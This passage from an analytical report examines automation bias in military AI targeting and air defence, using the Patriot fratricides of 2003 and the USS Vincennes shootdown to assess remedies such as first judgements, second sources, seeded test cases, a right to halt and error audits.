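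The May 2025 draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons includes measures against automation bias, but an agreement limited to such weapons could leave out software that only recommends targets. Governments were still negotiating in late 2026, and one disagreement is over how much control people must keep. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, reports that 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Britain's rules refer to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles to appropriate judgement and care.

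A government could satisfy any of these phrases and still buy the software based on the original briefing. None of them sets a maximum rate of wrong flags or a minimum number of schools in a test. Until a rule does, an official who wants those limits will have to write them into the contract.

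## Keeping judgement independent while a system is in use

Even if a ministry writes error limits into a contract, the outcome will depend on how a tired crew handles the software's mistakes once the system is in use. Armed forces have faced this problem in air defence since the 1980s. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, a combat system for warships, do much the same job, but the two services have run them very differently.

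### Patriot and Aegis

In their study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues find that the two systems have nearly the same levels of automation. In both, operators can identify each aircraft or missile on the radar by hand or let the computer do it. The computer can pick out threats and leave the firing to a person, or it can fire by itself unless someone stops it.

| | Army with Patriot, up to 2003 | Navy with Aegis |
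|---|---|---|
| Default | The computer fires unless someone stops it | People make the decisions |
| Crew's role | React quickly and trust the system | Several qualified sailors help to identify each contact |
| Training | Rote drills | Manuals warn that parts of the system may fail |

The Army chose its default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to think. But Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot's automatic mode came from a system built to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war, when almost everything on the radar would have been hostile.

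In the 2003 Iraq war, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy missiles that threatened defended areas and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot air-defence batteries stopped at least eight of the nine missiles. They also shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. These two mistakes amount to about 1 in 20,000 coalition flights, but 18 per cent of the 11 Patriot engagements that Hawley counted.

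After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before anything fired, but they left the system in automatic mode. Days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile hit the F/A-18 instead. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot, which Hawley considers unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

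Overtrust was only part of the problem. The equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones had already performed badly in exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, mainly blames a development process in which operators were consulted only when it was too late to change the design.

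After the second shootdown, the Air Force overcorrected by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. An incoming ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask, so the rule practically took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### The USS Vincennes

The Navy's preference for human decisions did not prevent a much deadlier mistake. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports a narrower claim, that Aegis gave the correct altitude, which showed that the plane was climbing.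 Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. A crew member labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter after picking up a military signal, possibly from another plane that was on the ground.

One of the crew kept reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the screen at that station showed it climbing. The senior air-defence officer had the same figures on the console directly in front but passed the report to the captain without checking them, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." Three others supported the report, and the captain had less than a minute to decide. The investigators could not tell whether the three had reached their view independently.

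The officer trusted a colleague and never looked at the computer's output, so this was not a simple case of algorithm aversion. The output was also hard to read. As *Machine Failing* recounts, an engineer with combat experience had argued in the 1970s for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, sometimes on a scratch pad. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. In that case, anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the Navy plane's descent.

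The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the false report settled the issue, while the head of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. The accidents show several points at which independent checks can fail, though there are too few of them to show which service has the safer approach.

### Recording a judgement first

One common proposal is to have analysts write down their own answer before they see the software's. An analyst who has already examined photographs of a warehouse, for example, can compare their own conclusion with the software's, and the record later shows whether the software changed their mind.

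Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice seems to help, but it is not enough by itself. Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments answered first, and some still switched to wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before they saw an AI's advice, for example by asking for an answer first. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice immediately with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, which could be a problem in a headquarters where staff can bypass steps that irritate them.

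The main drawback of first judgements is the time they take. If an analyst needs five minutes per building and the software flags 200 buildings a day, they would take nearly 17 hours of work a day. A headquarters could therefore require them only for every proposed strike and a random sample of other findings.

Many organisations ask staff to explain why they rejected a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that this discourages disagreement and makes the system's answer the default. A fairer rule would ask staff for a one-line reason whether they accept or reject the recommendation.

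### Second sources and the age of data

A second source is useful to the extent that it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 findings are wrong, and a check based on separate data catches seven of them, leaving three. If five of the 10 errors came from an old database that the check also uses, the check will miss all five and catch three or four of the others, leaving six or seven. On the USS Vincennes, four people agreed that the aircraft was descending, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

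A new drone flight would be a better check on the warehouse than a second program reading the same records, but a real target may move while the flight is carried out. Sometimes the separate data already exists but does not reach the people who need it. The Defense Science Board found that links between Patriot and other air-defence systems, including Aegis, were so weak that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

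Showing the source and age of data helps staff judge whether two findings are independent. For a report on a warehouse, for example, the display should give the date when someone last observed the warehouse, because the date of the last edit may only reflect a spelling correction. It should also show which findings rest on the same intercepted call.

Officials can ignore a label, as they reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. A firmer rule would keep any building off a strike list if nobody had looked at it in, say, 90 days. This would take staff time and sometimes delay a justified strike. Maven's new review of the underlying intelligence could do some of this checking, provided it uses newer data than the original finding.

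### Uncertainty and explanations

Reviews of automation bias give some guidance on what a system should display. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that the bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it supports the user's analysis. It is also stronger when users aren't shown how confident the system is in each case. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, mainly about medicine, lists similar remedies, including showing up-to-date confidence levels and providing information instead of recommendations, as well as training and making users accountable.

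An output such as "vehicles consistent with missile transport, 60 per cent, last seen in March" is probably safer than "strike". It is also slower to use, and the 60 per cent only helps if the developers have checked it against results in similar conditions.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy. Studies reviewed by Jovchevski and colleagues found that explanations do not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes make them accept more. A system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so explanations may make all its advice more persuasive.

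Suppose staff accept 60 of 100 right recommendations and 18 of 100 wrong ones. After the developers add explanations, staff accept 75 of the right ones and 33 of the wrong ones. They distrust the system less, because they now reject 25 right recommendations instead of 40. But they also accept 15 more wrong ones, so they still make 58 mistakes in 200 cases. Extra detail also reduced aversion to AI advice in the Israeli targeting experiments, but that alone doesn't show that it improved decisions.

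An explanation is more useful if it gives the analyst something to check. "The building resembles known missile stores" is hard to test, whereas the analyst can check "trucks arrived on these three nights" against particular photographs. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest adding prompts that make users reflect on their reasons, and built-in warnings that a particular output may be unreliable. They recommend both only for tasks without severe time pressure, which would include most planned strikes but not missile defence.

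### When to show people AI predictions

People might sometimes do better without seeing the AI's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with a fact-checking task. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against the actual results.

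| Arrangement | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide without seeing the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide after seeing one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people see its prediction for the rest | 74.9% |

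"Confident" meant a probability below about a third or above about two-thirds. The three-level version worked as well as exact probabilities, which suggests a simple display can be enough.

The AI alone would have scored about 73.3 per cent, so people who saw all its predictions did slightly worse than if they had copied them. People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure, yet they still overruled the AI too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Recording a judgement first could add to this overconfidence if people then become attached to their answer, but the researchers did not test a system that collects the person's answer before showing the AI's.

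Letting software decide the cases it is confident about might suit a first search of satellite images, where most errors only waste an analyst's time, but it would be a bad rule for approving strikes. The experiment counted both kinds of mistake as equally serious, and its probabilities were reliable. Under the same rule, no one would have checked most of the mistakes made by a program like the Air Force's, which was confident but usually wrong after a change of sensor.

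The best division of work also changes as AI improves. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best combination of people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. This makes it more important in military work to give the reviewer information the software lacks, such as a report from someone in the town.

### Seeded test cases

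A seeded test case is a finding with a known answer that a supervisor places among real findings. The analyst handles it as usual and learns the answer afterwards. Airports use the same method. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapons were not real.

Seeding addresses people's tendency to miss rare things. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Similarly, an analyst whose software is almost always right may be poor at spotting the exceptions. Seeding makes exceptions more common and gives the analyst feedback that the real work seldom provides.

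Supervisors should plant correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, or staff could pass the tests by rejecting everything. They should also include cases in which the software fails to flag a real threat, to catch errors of omission. The cases need to be hard to recognise as tests, and someone has to keep writing new ones.

The serious danger is that a seeded target leads to a real order. The confusion over the word "ready" in 2003 shows how easily people can misunderstand each other under pressure. Supervisors would have to remove every seeded case before the findings left the analysts' room, so the method tests analysts better than it tests commanders. Commanders could face similar cases in exercises.

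### Dissent and the right to halt

On the Vincennes, one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody followed this up. A headquarters could assign one person to argue against each important finding, and require the commander to hear that person before deciding. In the warehouse case, the dissenter might look for evidence of farming and ask what the photographs would show if the building held fertiliser.

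Heng, who writes about AI and decisions to use force, argues that such challenges to groupthink become more relevant as decision-support systems spread. But they can become a formality. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people assigned to play devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed. It would therefore be better to pick someone who already has doubts, if there is one, and give them access to the original data. This takes an experienced person away from other work, so it is probably practical for a decision to go to war or to strike near a school, but not for every item on a long list.

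A right to halt lets a junior analyst stop a strike until someone answers a specific doubt. Its value depends on whether the system waits for approval or fires unless someone intervenes, because in the second case an operator who hesitates allows the shot. Staff also need to know that a halt will not damage their careers, even if the target turns out to be real.

That need not remove accountability. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Making them accountable for a different part of the task did not help. A commander who judges analysts by how many targets they approve is therefore likely to get careless approvals. Reviewing each analyst's halts and approvals together over several months would be better.

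Halting can lead to deaths when a missile is already on its way. Even in less urgent work, intervention is not always safer. Kahn gives the example of Navy pilots, who must monitor a carrier launch without touching the control stick. For planned strikes, a time limit on each halt would reduce the harm done by halting, as long as the strike does not go ahead automatically when the time runs out.

### Training operators and senior officials

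Training is the remedy governments mention most often, and the West Point experiment gives it some support, although it did not test training directly. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians and were more likely to look at the AI's confidence indicators, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that training "could be effective" and that the cadets were probably not representative of the military.

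Experienced people still make these errors. In a 1992 flight-simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist gave pilots an incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist. In a later study, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

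After 1991 the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews because it assumed that a more automated system needed less expertise. After 2003 it accepted that the system could be wrong and taught trainees to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were still not much longer and that soldiers moved on before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley recommends practice on hard cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely. Crews also need to learn when not to intervene, since people who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed by a mass missile attack.

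Senior officials need different training, because they rarely see the screens. The captain of the Vincennes relied on officers for the air picture and considered them better trained to read the displays. A captain or minister can instead learn how to question a report. They could practise on ten briefings, three of which contain a serious error, and ask the staff any questions before deciding. They could usefully ask when someone last saw the target, which sources share data, and who disagreed. Afterwards, they would learn which briefings were wrong.

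Heng proposes managing automation bias in decisions to go to war through AI education for the people involved, audit trails, and a culture that allows challenge. These are reasonable ideas, but a government may find it hard to tell whether they are working. An exercise like the one above would at least produce a score, and officials could repeat it six months later to see whether the effects of the training had lasted. It would take half a day of a minister's time, which may be the hardest part to get approved.

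### Which error to fix first

An audit can show whether a unit's main problem is overtrust or aversion. In an invented example, a team handles 200 findings a day, and its supervisor adds eight seeded cases each day, half with right recommendations and half with wrong ones. After 25 working days, the team has seen 100 of each, accepting 18 of the wrong recommendations and rejecting 40 of the right ones.

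If both errors are equally bad, aversion is the bigger problem in this sample. But in real work the system is probably right much more than half the time, so the supervisor has to adjust the totals. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, then out of 1,000 recommendations the team accepts 18 of the 100 wrong ones and rejects 360 of the 900 right ones.

| Real recommendations that are right | Wrong ones accepted, per 1,000 | Right ones rejected, per 1,000 | Break-even cost ratio |
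|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 200 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 18 | 360 | 20 |
| 98% | About 4 | 392 | 109 |

The last column shows how many times as harmful accepting a wrong recommendation must be as rejecting a right one for the two kinds of error to do equal total harm. At 90 per cent, a commander who thinks that bombing a fertiliser warehouse is 50 times as bad as leaving a missile store for another day should work on reducing wrong acceptances first. If the missiles are about to be launched at a city, missing them could be just as bad as bombing the wrong building, and the unit should first work on rejecting fewer right recommendations.

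The commander must also consider how a remedy for one kind of error affects the other. Suppose that requiring an independent second source would cut the share of wrong recommendations accepted from 18 to 9 per cent, but raise the share of correct ones rejected from 40 to 45 per cent. If 90 per cent of the system's recommendations are correct, the rule would prevent nine bad strikes per 1,000 recommendations and lose 45 good ones. The rule is worthwhile if a bad strike is more than five times as harmful as the loss of a good one.

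With only 100 cases of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be from 12 to 27 per cent for wrong acceptances and from 31 to 50 per cent for wrongful rejections. The estimates also depend on staff treating seeded cases like real ones.

The priorities change if the software is warning of civilians at the target, because rejecting a true warning may kill them. With the same audit results, the 40 rejections would be the more urgent problem, and a general lecture on the dangers of trusting AI could make such rejections more frequent.
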